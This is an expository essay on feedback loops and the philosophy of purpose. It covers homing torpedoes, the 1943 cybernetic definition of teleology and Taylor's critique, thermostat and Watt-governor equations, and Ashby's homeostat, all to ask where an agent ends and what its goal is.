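# Feedback loops between agents and their environments, and the problem of saying whose goal is being pursued

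## What a feedback loop is, and the first attempt to define purpose by it

In a feedback loop, a system acts on its surroundings and then senses the resulting change. Thermostats, steam engines with governors, living bodies and much software work this way. Control theory is the branch of engineering that designs such loops. Cybernetics, named after a 1948 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, tried to describe them in one vocabulary for both machines and animals.

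Loops of this kind tend to look purposeful. A governor closes the steam valve when the engine runs fast and opens it when the engine runs slow, and an onlooker will readily say that it is trying to keep the speed steady. It is much harder to say which part of the system is trying, or whether the goal is a steady engine speed or something else, such as a steady angle of the governor's arms.

### A torpedo that follows sound

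One kind of torpedo homes on the noise of a ship's propellers using two underwater microphones, one on each side of its nose. When the ship lies off to the right, the right-hand microphone picks up more sound than the left, and a circuit swings the rudder to the right in proportion to the difference. As the torpedo turns, the difference shrinks and the circuit eases the rudder back. Engineers call this a closed loop, meaning that a system's outputs change its surroundings and those changes return as its inputs.

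Control theory has names for the parts. The circuit is the controller, the part that people describe as doing the regulating. The rudder, the hull and the water around them make up the plant, the part they describe as being regulated. The circuit compares the difference in loudness between the microphones with a reference value of zero, which corresponds to sound from dead ahead, and the gap between the two is the error. A cross-current that pushes the nose aside is a disturbance, an influence from outside the loop that would change the torpedo's heading if nothing opposed it. The controlled variable is the bearing of the sound, which the loop keeps close to dead ahead despite currents. The policy is the rule that leads from what the circuit senses to what it does (turn towards the louder side, and harder when the difference is larger).

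A little arithmetic shows how such a loop behaves. Let e be the angle in degrees between the torpedo's nose and the ship, with the ship far enough away that its bearing barely changes from one second to the next. Suppose that every second the circuit turns the torpedo by k times e, while a current pushes the nose d degrees the wrong way. One second later the angle is

e′ = e − k·e + d = (1 − k)·e + d.

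The number k is the gain, which measures how strongly the controller's output responds to a given error. With k = 0.5 and no current, an angle of 40 degrees falls to 20, then 10, then 5. Feedback that shrinks a departure is negative feedback. With a steady current of 5 degrees a second, the angle settles at d/k, or 10 degrees, where each second's correction cancels the current's push. If the wires from the microphones are crossed, the torpedo turns away from the louder side. The gain becomes −0.5, and the angle grows from 40 to 60 to 90. Feedback that enlarges a departure is positive feedback. Too high a gain can also make the error grow, even when the wires are connected correctly. At k = 2.5, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the angle goes from 40 to −60, then 90, then −135.

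A gun works differently. Once the shell leaves the barrel, the ship's later movements don't affect its flight. The causes run one way, from aim to trajectory to splash. In the torpedo, the rudder's position depends on the sound at the microphones, which in turn depends on where the rudder was a moment earlier. Each step is ordinary cause and effect, but over time the sound steers the torpedo and the torpedo's steering changes the sound.

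### The definition of 1943

The idea that purpose might consist in such a loop came out of war work. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to extrapolate from an aircraft's track to where the aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between a current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow then worked with Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, to extend this idea to machines, animals and people.

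Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, held that teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve, had been discredited chiefly because people took it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect. They argued that science had then discarded the useful notion of purpose along with backwards causation. They proposed to recover purpose by looking at behaviour alone, which they defined as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. This means taking an object, "relatively abstracted from its surroundings", and examining its output (any change it produces in the surroundings), its input (any outside event that modifies it) and the relation between them, without considering what the object contains.

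They then divided behaviour by a series of either-or cuts:

- Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy of its own output, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Otherwise it is random. A roulette wheel has no purpose in this sense, and neither does a clock, since its movement heads for no particular final condition.
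- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog does not qualify, because the movement is over before any signal from the frog could correct it.
- Teleological behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba simply follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and throwing a stone at a moving target takes a prediction of two paths at once.

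Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as teleological and called such machines "intrinsically purposeful". Their final definition limits teleological behaviour to behaviour controlled by the error, the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". They treated this as equivalent to control by negative feedback. The definition doesn't require the future to affect the present. The torpedo's rudder responds to the current bearing of the sound it is tracking, and any collision results from ordinary causes that precede it.

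The approach produced a hypothesis about the brain. The paper describes a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots it, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots again, missing in growing oscillations like the torpedo with too high a gain. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something similar. Their hands are steady at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings wider and wider until the water spills. The three men suggested from this likeness that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They reached this hypothesis by treating a patient and a machine as the same sort of object, and it is probably the paper's best argument for doing so.

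The definition's wording shows a weakness, though. Rosenblueth and colleagues insisted that human purpose is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. A person who picks up a glass selects the purpose, and the muscles follow. For everything else, they relied on what "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They conceded that the definition of purposeful behaviour was vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because they found it useful.

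The opening phrase also assumes that somebody has decided where the object stops, since only then does it have inputs and outputs. An observer draws this boundary between what counts as the agent and what counts as its environment. If the boundary is the torpedo's hull, the input is sound and the output is movement through the water. If the boundary encloses only the circuit, the input is a pair of voltages, the output is a signal to the rudder, and the hull is part of the environment. If it encloses both torpedo and ship, the sound never crosses it, so there is no input to carry a correction. The description then no longer includes purposeful behaviour, although nothing in the sea has changed. The paper states that its either-or divisions are arbitrary, but it gives no rule for drawing the boundary, which has to be done first.

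### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, objected to nearly all of this. Some of the complaints in his *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) concern wording. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the paper he was criticising uses once and never explains, and which Taylor took to mean no more than a mutual relationship. The wording matters because any boulder that rolls downhill ends in a definite spatial relation to the valley floor, and only the clauses about energy and feedback can then prevent it from counting as having a goal.

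He tested those clauses with a torpedo that has no homing gear and is tied by its nose to a rope from a ship. As the ship pulls in the rope, the torpedo reaches the ship. If a wave knocks it sideways, the rope straightens it out. The end state is the same as before and the loop corrects disturbances, but hardly anybody would call this torpedo purposeful. The 1943 classification excludes it because the ship supplies the energy, which makes the torpedo passive, and only active behaviour can be purposeful. That answer is weak because it makes purpose depend on where the energy comes from. If the torpedo had its own engine and the rope only steered it, the energy clause would no longer exclude it.

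Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The original definition describes feedback as control by the margin of error relative to a goal. One must know the goal to find the feedback, so using the feedback to identify the goal would be circular. In a footnote, Taylor rephrased negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as a case in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. This version avoids the circularity, but it is too broad if it also covers a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, as it arguably does.

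Two of the three, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They began by listing what Taylor had attacked (the criteria for purpose, the definition of behaviour, the treatment of vagueness, "correlation", the claim that a system may reach a final condition) and remarked that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. They regarded some of his points as merely verbal and continued to apply the word "purpose" to machines. They also complained that he had offered no account of purpose himself, which they thought weakened his case.

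Taylor admitted that he had offered no definition of his own, but not that this weakened his criticism. He was surely right, since a critic can show that a definition admits the wrong things without having a better one. He granted that Wiener and Rosenblueth's reply had cleared up some difficulties, then gave his own account, on which purpose involves belief and desire. He meant both words broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also noted that the philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis as Wiener and Rosenblueth's in 1917, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. The two sides still disagreed about method, because Wiener and Rosenblueth wanted to infer purpose from behaviour and Taylor thought that behaviour alone would never single out the goal.

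### Where the torpedo's goal lies

The 1943 definition needs an observer to name a final state, but not every state the observer could name passes the test of an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. For example, a torpedo that misses will run out of fuel and come to rest on the seabed. Somebody could call the seabed its goal, since its distance from the seabed also shrinks in the end. But while a torpedo pushed off course when running turns back towards the sound, one pushed sideways when sinking makes no correction and lands somewhere else.

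Other candidate goals remain. As long as the ship is the only loud thing in the water, "reach the ship" and "reach the source of the sound" fit every run equally well. If the ship tows a noisemaker on a long cable, the torpedo goes for the noisemaker, and only "reach the source of the sound" still fits. Even that may overstate what the torpedo does. If two equally loud noisemakers are at the same distance, one to the left and one to the right, a circuit that only balances its microphones will at first point the torpedo at the empty water between them. The loop therefore controls a balance of sound. The people who built it wanted to sink ships, and they relied on the fact that in most seas balancing the sound leads the torpedo to a ship.

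The 1943 paper leaves open where the goal is. It uses the word both for an object in the world, a "moving luminous goal" that sends signals, and for a final condition, a relation between the behaving object and something else, without noting the difference. On a Duke University page, the biologist Daniel McShea emphasizes what is outside the machine. He describes every goal-directed system as a thing that moves within a larger field that directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound that spreads from the target ship. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea add that describing only the mechanism, part by part, is not enough to make sense of such systems.

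The sound field explains why the torpedo turns left today and right tomorrow, which the circuit diagram cannot. But a torpedo with its microphone wires crossed will flee from the same field, so the sound alone does not determine whether the goal is approach or escape. The wiring alone does not determine the destination either, since it sets a target value of zero and contains nothing about ships. Changing either the field or the wiring changes the end state, which favours locating the goal in the relation between them. But a relation is an odd thing to call the torpedo's own goal, and it does not show what inside the machine represents that goal, if anything does. *The Things We Do*, a later book on purposeful behaviour, argues that the early cyberneticians left it unclear how a feedback system represents a purpose and where the purpose comes from.

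Perhaps nothing inside a system needs to represent its goal. *Goal attributions in biology* asks whether statements that attribute goals are literally true and, if they are not, whether they are an anthropomorphic bias that science should drop or a valuable heuristic. Someone who uses them as a heuristic makes an as-if attribution, treating a system as though it had a goal without claiming that one is stored inside it.

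The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known theory of such attributions, starting in the 1970s. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player does better against a program this way than by tracing its circuits (the physical stance) or reasoning from what its designers built it to do (the design stance). Dennett held that if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and richly, the system really does have beliefs and desires, in the only sense he thought the words had. Others have since put the stance into mathematical form. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*,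 agreed with Dennett that it was too early to give up explaining animal behaviour by desires and beliefs, but expected the paper in which Dennett said so to do more harm than good.

Dennett's stance keeps Taylor's belief and desire but treats them as things an observer attributes to a system. An observer can explain the torpedo's behavior in more than one way, since "it wants the ship and mistakes the noisemaker for one" predicts the same turn as "it wants the noise". The stance also works equally well for the torpedo alone and for the torpedo together with the crew who sent it to sink the ship. Any loop therefore raises the questions of which part is the agent and what its goal is, and the answer to one may change the answer to the other.

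## A thermostat and its room

A thermostat that heats a room is the standard first example of a feedback loop. Two short equations describe the whole loop. They show why people say that the thermostat regulates the room, and in what precise sense the room also regulates the thermostat.

### The heat balance

Many household thermostats only switch a heater on and off. The algebra is simpler for a thermostat that can run its heater at any level and gives more heat the colder the room is. Let T be the temperature of the room, To the temperature outside and r the setting on the dial, which is the reference value. The heater supplies heat at a rate h. Heat escapes through the walls at a rate k(T − To), where k is large for a draughty room and small for a well-insulated one. The temperature changes in proportion to the difference between the two:

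dT/dt ∝ h − k(T − To).

The thermostat sets h = g(r − T), where g is the gain. The room stops warming or cooling when the heat coming in equals the heat going out, so g(r − T) = k(T − To). Solving for T gives the steady temperature

T* = (k·To + g·r)/(k + g).

With k = 1, g = 9 and the dial set to 20 degrees, T* is 180/10, or 18 degrees, when it is 0 degrees outside, and the heater runs at 9 × (20 − 18) = 18 units. When it is 10 degrees outside, T* is 190/10, or 19 degrees, and the heater runs at 9 units. The room never reaches 20, because at 20 the heater would be off. The torpedo in a cross-current settled a few degrees off its target for the same reason.

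The steady temperature is a weighted average of the dial setting and the outside temperature, with weights g and k. A diagram by the systems scientist Donella Meadows, reproduced in Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020), shows heat flowing in from the furnace and out through the walls. The difference between the desired and actual temperatures drives the inflow, and the difference between the inside and outside temperatures drives the outflow. In *Loop B1*, a learning exercise adapted from Meadows's book, Boillat describes these as two competing loops that each pull the temperature towards a different goal. In the algebra, the weather acts just like a second thermostat with its dial at To and a gain of k. The equation for T does not show which temperature, 20 degrees or 0 degrees, is the goal and which is the disturbance.

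### The room as regulator

So far the heater has responded instantly, which makes its output a mere by-product of the temperature. A real radiator takes time to warm up and cool down. With a short lag τ, and with time measured in units that make the constant of proportionality 1, the loop becomes a pair of coupled equations:

dT/dt = h − k(T − To)

τ·dh/dt = g(r − T) − h.

In the lower equation, the heater's output moves gradually towards the level the thermostat sets. More heat raises the temperature, which in turn reduces the heater's output, so the loop counteracts a deviation in either variable.

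If somebody briefly opens a window and the room drops from 18 degrees to 17, the thermostat calls for 27 units instead of 18, the heater's output climbs, and the room warms up again. If somebody instead briefly forces the heater up to 25 units, the room warms above 18 degrees, the thermostat calls for less than 18 units, and the output comes back down. Both deviations die away for any positive k, g and τ, sometimes after a few swings past the steady value.

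Some of that recovery would happen without any loop, since a warm room loses its extra heat through the walls. A lasting push shows how much the loop contributes. If somebody lights a stove that adds 10 units of heat while the heater is jammed at 18 units, the room warms from 18 degrees to 28. With the loop working, it warms only to 19. Suppose instead that a fault in the burner adds 10 units to whatever the thermostat calls for. If something else held the room at 18 degrees, the heater's output would rise from 18 units to 28. With the loop working, the room warms to 19 degrees, the thermostat calls for only 9 units, and the output settles at 19. In both cases the loop reduces a change of 10 to a change of 1. In general, it divides the change by 1 + g/k, both for the room's temperature and for the heater's output.

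In this sense the room regulates the thermostat and its heater. We can treat the heater as the plant and the room as a controller that senses h and produces a temperature of To + h/k. The controller's reference value would be a heater output of zero. If the room stayed at 0 degrees however hard the heater ran, the thermostat would call for 180 units, but the room's warming reduces this to 18. Someone who had only the numbers could say that the room was trying to turn the heater off.

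A thermostat can be seen as optimising its environment, or the environment as optimising the thermostat. People on forums about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, credit this point to the researcher John Wentworth. Neither seems to be optimising if the word is reserved for systems that store a model of the world and search through possible actions, but that doesn't give either a better claim to be the regulator. Cyberneticians had noticed the symmetry earlier. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, Glanville (1982) argued that a thermostat is switched by the temperature around it, which the heating system helps to produce, so the heating system "at least partially controls the thermostat". He concluded that which part of a feedback system is the controller depends on a point of view.

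### What could break the symmetry

Most people will still feel that the thermostat is in charge, most obviously because the temperature stays nearly constant while the heater's output goes up and down. The table gives the steady values for the room described above and for a draughty room with a weak thermostat, starting from 0 degrees outside and a dial at 20.

| Change | T (k = 1, g = 9) | h (k = 1, g = 9) | T (k = 9, g = 1) | h (k = 9, g = 1) |
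|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Outside warms from 0 to 10 | 19 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Dial goes from 20 to 30 | 27 | 27 | 3 | 27 |
| Burner fault adds 10 units | 19 | 19 | 3 | 27 |

In the well-insulated room, ten degrees of warming outside raises the temperature by one degree and lowers the heater's output by nine units. Degrees and units of heat are different quantities, so comparing the two numbers proves little. A better test is to hold each variable fixed in turn. If the heater is fixed at 18 units, the same change in the weather takes the room from 18 degrees to 28. If something else holds the temperature at 18 degrees, the heater's output doesn't change. So changes in the heater's output keep the temperature steady when the weather changes, but changes in the temperature don't keep the heater's output steady. Following the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, Bateson (1972)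 makes the general point in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* that fixing the variables that normally fluctuate in such a system upsets the ones that normally stay constant.

This asymmetry depends on where the disturbance enters. When a burner fault disturbs the heater, the one-degree rise in temperature stops the output from going to 28. Weather, sunshine and open doors are far more common disturbances than burner faults, which is probably why it seems so natural to call the thermostat the regulator.

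The loop's protection also depends on the numbers. In the draughty room, the weather raises the temperature from 2 degrees to 11, nine-tenths of the change outdoors, so the loop gives little protection. The heater still goes from 18 units to 9, exactly as before. Turning the dial up by ten degrees warms the room by only one. Anyone using these figures to guess which external value was the reference and which the disturbance would get them the wrong way round. Yet the device is still a thermostat, and the equations have the same form. Engineers can also make the heater's output keep climbing for as long as any error remains. The room then settles at exactly 20 degrees whatever the weather, and the heater absorbs the whole change, going from 20 units to 10. Sensitivity shows which variable the loop protects, from which disturbances and how well. It is a matter of degree, and no particular value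 of g/k turns a device into a controller.

The dial is a different kind of evidence, because a person can turn it and watch the room's temperature follow. In the strong loop, turning the dial by ten degrees moves the temperature by nine, while doubling the heater's output for each degree of error moves it only from 18 to about 18.9. The dial is therefore a good way to control the temperature at which the loop settles. Changing the room's insulation similarly controls the heater's output. Insulation that halves k, from 1 to 0.5, cuts that output from 18 units to about 9.5 and raises the temperature by less than a degree. If anything, insulation is the more selective control, since the dial changes the heater's output as well as the temperature.

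The thermostat compares a measured temperature with a set temperature and acts on the difference. The room makes no comparison, since no part of it stores a target for the heater's output or measures how far the output is from one. The adjustable set temperature therefore shows that a target is stored in the device, where somebody can read it and change it without rebuilding anything. But the temperature the loop drives the room toward may differ from the number on the dial. If a cold draught makes the sensor read ten degrees low, the effect is the same as turning the dial up by ten.

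Many regulating loops have no stored reference value. Steven Byrnes, criticising a series of essays that treats the brain as a collection of thermostat-like "governors", gives the example of some hunger-related neurons in the hypothalamus. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons affect pain tolerance, how much energy the body burns for warmth and, he thinks indirectly, the feeling of hunger. He is sure that this is feedback control, but says it only "kinda" has a setpoint and a comparator. Some researchers speak of "settling points" in such cases. The lack of a stored reference value is therefore not evidence against regulation, even though finding one is good evidence that the system regulates towards that value.

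The thermostat and the room also differ in their power supply. A thermostat's signal may take only a fraction of a watt, but it releases kilowatts from a gas main or an electricity cable. The room affects the thermostat only through a little warmth reaching a sensor. Some philosophers of biology make such differences central to their accounts of agency. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to be the source of activity in its environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. They also require it to define its own individuality and to regulate its activity in relation to norms.

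A separate power source shows that a small signal controls a large flow of energy, and in which direction, but not which part is regulating. The gas main is outside the thermostat's casing, as is the room, so someone has to draw a boundary around the thermostat, boiler and fuel before the activity can count as the thermostat's own. Regulation also doesn't need amplification. Some greenhouses have a vent that opens when a cylinder of wax warms and expands. The air that the vent cools supplies the energy to lift it, and the greenhouse still stays cooler. The energy clause in the 1943 definition of purpose had the same problem.

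The remaining difference is in what the builders intended, since somebody made the thermostat to keep a room warm and nobody made the room to keep a heater's output down. This purpose explains why the thermostat exists and why its dial is marked in degrees. It also gives us a standard for calling the weak thermostat in the draughty room a bad one, whereas the equations describe it only as different. On one view, discussed later with the case of the mouse and the cheese, a thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that designed it.

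But the quantity a loop controls can differ from the one its designer cares about. Researchers who want to know how fast a house loses heat put electric heaters inside, hold the temperature steady with a thermostat, and record the power. They care about the heat loss and keep the temperature constant only to measure it. Their intention establishes what the loop is for, but finding out what it holds steady still requires a test, such as opening a window and seeing whether the temperature or the power stays the same.

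### Watt's governor and its engine

The same questions apply to the centrifugal governor, which James Watt borrowed from windmills and fitted to steam engines, but everyday speech helps less in answering them. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve.

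Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the equations in a form that goes back to work by James Clerk Maxwell in 1868. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with the thermostat's, they are

θ″ = n²ω²·sin θ·cos θ − (γ/l)·sin θ − (b/m)·θ′

J·ω′ = c·cos θ − L.

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the speed of the engine; a dash marks a rate of change. The upper equation has three terms: the spin throwing the balls outwards, gravity (γ) pulling them down, and friction (b) damping their movement. The gear ratio n links spindle to flywheel, l is the length of an arm and m the mass of a ball. In the lower equation J measures how hard the flywheel is to speed up, L is the load on the engine, and c relates the height of the balls to the turning force of the steam. Everything comes to rest when

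cos θ* = L/c and n²ω*² = γ/(l·cos θ*).

If the load is half of c, the arms settle at 60 degrees. If the load rises by a tenth, they settle at about 57 degrees and the engine runs about 5 per cent slower. Like the thermostat, the governor leaves a small lasting error. If the arms were jammed, the engine in this model would keep slowing for as long as the extra load remained.

An onlooker could say that the loop keeps the speed steady or that it keeps the arms steady. Baltieri and colleagues choose the arms, describing the governor as an agent that stabilises the angle it "perceives" by working the valve. They note that this is equivalent to the usual description because each speed corresponds to one angle. That holds as long as nobody alters the machine. If the gear ratio is increased by a tenth, then according to the equations the arms return to exactly 60 degrees but the engine runs about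 9 per cent slower. Watt wanted a steady speed, and the governor gave him one because the load on an engine changes from day to day while its gearing stays the same.

Bateson called the word "governor" a misnomer if it implies that this part has unilateral control. The governor's behaviour depends on the rest of the engine, and so indirectly on its own earlier behaviour. Whether the system settles, oscillates or runs away depends on the combined effect of all the steps in the circuit and on how long a change takes to travel round it, and the governor controls neither. Bateson was right that no part has unilateral control, but the parts may still contribute unequally, as the two thermostats in the table show.

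In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to attack the idea that thinking is computation. He imagined a computational governor that would do the same job in steps. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed in the pressure and then in the valve, move the valve, and start again. This device would represent the speed in one stage and act on that representation in a later one. Watt's governor has no such stages, and van Gelder held that its arm angle does not represent the engine's speed. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) summed up his wider thesis in the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis.

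He had four arguments about the arms, which Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, quoted and answered in 1998:

- Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that they do so in effect. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt put in the spindle and arms to turn the speed into an angle, a form that the valve linkage could use.
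- A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, and added that a representation also needs a user, which here is the valve.
- There isn't even a proper correlation, because the angle lags behind the speed except at equilibrium. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late or wrong. A detector for radiation leaks that has only ever given false alarms still represents leaks.
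- Angle and speed are at all times "both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", a relationship that van Gelder thought too subtle for the notion of representation. Bechtel saw no reason why one thing could not stand in for another while also changing it.

The last argument bears most directly on whether to call something a controller. Van Gelder was right that there is no moment at which the governor has finished measuring and begun to act, and the same is true of the thermostat with a lag, whose two equations apply at the same time. But measuring and acting are still distinct roles, even when the influence is continuous and mutual. If a mechanic unhooks the linkage and spins the spindle faster, the arms rise, and if he lifts the arms with the linkage attached, the engine slows down. Each half of the loop is an ordinary one-way dependence that one can study alone.

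Bechtel has the better of the exchange about standing in, I would say, if the narrator were allowed an opinion.

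## Ashby's homeostat: four identical units with no fixed organism

The builders of thermostats and governors meant one part to do the regulating. The homeostat, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s, has no such part. It stood in his laboratory at Barnwood House, a mental hospital on the outskirts of Gloucester. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared it to four storage batteries in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each box. Ashby thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain that anyone had yet designed. This was a large claim, but the machine can recover from faults that would ruin a thermostat, and it is hard to say which of the boxes is responsible for the recovery.

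### Magnets, coils and stepping switches

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) describes four units, each with a magnet carrying a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end. The wire picks up a voltage that depends on where the magnet points, and an electronic valve turns the voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's angle from its central position. Each unit sends this current to the other three and receives a current from each of them. The incoming currents run through coils that twist the unit's magnet one way or the other, and a fourth coil carries the unit's own output back to it. When one magnet moves, the others move too, and their movement in turn affects the first.

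Every connection has two settings, one for its direction (whether a swing to the right pushes the receiving magnet right or left) and one for its strength. With some combinations, the magnets come to rest at the centre and return there after one is pushed aside, while with others even a small movement grows until the magnets are far over to one side.

The operator can set the connections by hand or let stepping switches set them. Each unit has one switch with 25 positions, which Ashby filled with components whose values he took from a printed table of random numbers. The four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. A switch stays where it is while its unit's magnet is near the centre. When the magnet swings past about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the switch moves one position at regular intervals until the magnet comes back. Because the values are random, a new position may be no better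 than the last.

The 45-degree limit represents survival. Ashby called the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to stay alive "essential variables". Blood pressure is one and hair length isn't, because a fall in blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill a man, while cutting his hair from four inches to one won't. Ashby thought that an observer could identify the essential variables without knowing any physiology, by starting members of a species in many different states and seeing which disturbances die away and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different.

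*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) borrows Ashby's term "essential variables", but its variables are derived from a system's dynamics "rather than stipulated". Among other conditions, the system's own actions must affect the variables, and the variables must be able to bring the system closer to ceasing to exist. A language model's weights don't qualify, on this account, because the model neither avoids nor repairs damage to them. The contrast with stipulation is fair to the homeostat, though a little unfair to Ashby's treatment of animals, for which he did offer a procedure for identifying the variables. In the homeostat, nothing dies when a magnet passes 45 degrees, and the relay closes there only because Ashby built it that way.

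### How an unstable arrangement becomes a stable one

Two units are enough to show the principle. Let x and y be the angles of their magnets. In a simplified version, each magnet drifts back towards the centre at a rate equal to its own angle, and the other magnet pushes it:

dx/dt = −x + a·y

dy/dt = −y + b·x.

Here a is the strength and direction of the connection from the second unit to the first, and b is the strength and direction of the connection from the first to the second. A small disturbance dies away if a·b is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. With a = 2 and b = −2, the product is −4, and the magnets swing a few times and settle. Reversing the second connection makes b = 2 and the product 4, and both magnets move away from the centre. Stability depends only on the product, so neither connection is right or wrong by itself.

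Now the first unit's stepping switch controls a. After the reversal, the magnets diverge until they pass 45 degrees, and the switch replaces a with a random value. If the new value is above one half, the product is still above 1, the magnets stay beyond the limit, and the switch steps again. If it is below one half, the magnets start back towards the centre. Once they are inside the limit, the relay opens, the switch stops, and a keeps its value. If the magnets don't get back inside the limit before the switch steps again, a setting that would have been stable from a better starting point may be lost.

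Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. An ordinary stable system corrects a disturbance, while an ultrastable one also changes its own connections when the existing ones fail. Nothing in the homeostat measures how good a setting is or stores a description of the right one. A setting is replaced if it drives the magnets past the limit, and otherwise it stays. Ashby compared this process to natural selection.

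Ashby recorded a trial with such a pair. He controlled the connection from Unit 1 to Unit 2 by hand and left the connection from Unit 2 to Unit 1 to the stepping switch. At first, when he pushed magnet 2 up, magnet 1 also went up, and both returned to the centre. He then reversed the hand-controlled connection. The magnets ran past their limits, and the switch moved one step, to a value that happened to be stable. When he pushed magnet 2 up again, magnet 1 went down, because the switch had reversed its own connection and so cancelled his reversal. When he reversed the hand-controlled connection again, the switch took three steps to find a stable value.

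The torpedo with crossed wires had no such remedy. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons backwards, the automatic pilot makes every roll worse until the aircraft is lost. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but only until the roll passed the limit and the homeostat began to change its own connections.

Ultrastability works in a machine as small as the homeostat, but it can become too slow as the number of variables grows. If each extra variable halved the chance that a random setting is stable, ten variables would take about a thousand trials on average, and a hundred would take longer than anyone could wait. Ashby conceded that ultrastability is inadequate for systems in which every variable is active all the time, and he devoted several later chapters to ways around this.

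*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) describes ultrastability as a second-order feedback loop, since one loop moves the magnets and another changes how the first one works. It interprets such systems as reorganising to preserve internal norms, which brings Ashby close to the enactivists, philosophers who hold that living things have purposes of their own. Ashby's discussion of what he called the control of aim suggests more caution. He imagined an ultrastable system U that keeps its variables between 0 and 10 and is linked to some outside quantity A by a device that transmits 5A − 20. U will settle only on connections that hold A between 4 and 6. If the device transmits 5A + 5 instead, U will hold A between −1 and 1. Its goal in the outside world has moved from 5 to 0, although its internal limits have not changed. In another of his examples, a machine that goes towards bright light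 seeks red places when fitted with a red filter and green places when somebody swaps in a green one.

### Fourteen ways to divide four units

The four units are identical, so nothing in their construction marks one of them as the organism. An experimenter may call Unit 1 the organism and the other three its environment, or set Units 1 and 2 against Units 3 and 4. There are fourteen ways to divide the units into an organism and an environment, and none requires changing the machine. A British Library blog post (2016) describes all four vanes as moving in reaction to "their respective environments", which makes every unit both an organism and part of the environment of the other three.

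Ashby defined an organism's environment as all the variables whose changes affect the organism, together with all the variables that its behaviour changes. He meant this "in a purely functional, not a material, sense". For a person riding a bicycle, he listed the angle of the handlebars, the sideways speed of the points where the wheels touch the road, the distance from the line between those points to the spot below the rider's centre of gravity, and the rider's tilt. He added that the tilt could be assigned to either the rider or the environment. Because the definition begins with "Given an organism", it applies only after somebody has said where the organism stops, as does the 1943 definition of behaviour.

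Ashby accepted this. He wrote that anatomy provides an obvious line between organism and environment at the skin, but that functionally the line is "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". When a mechanic with an artificial arm struggles to repair an engine, the arm can count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. A sculptor's chisel can belong to whatever is shaping the marble, or to the material that his nervous system is trying to control. The line can also move inwards. The bones of the sculptor's arm may be environment to his nervous system, and a child learning to chew has to deal with its tongue as well as the bread.

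Moving the boundary between organism and environment can also help explain how an animal adapts. Early in the twentieth century, a researcher named Marina cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them the wrong way round. He was surprised to find that, after the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. This looks different from learning to push a lever that the monkey used to pull if the boundary is drawn around the monkey. But if it is drawn around the cerebral cortex, the muscles and the lever are both part of the environment, and in each case the cortex must reverse an output because something outside it has been reversed. Ashby therefore expected one process to account for both. His two-unit trial shows that a simple mechanism could do this, but not that the cortex contains such a mechanism.

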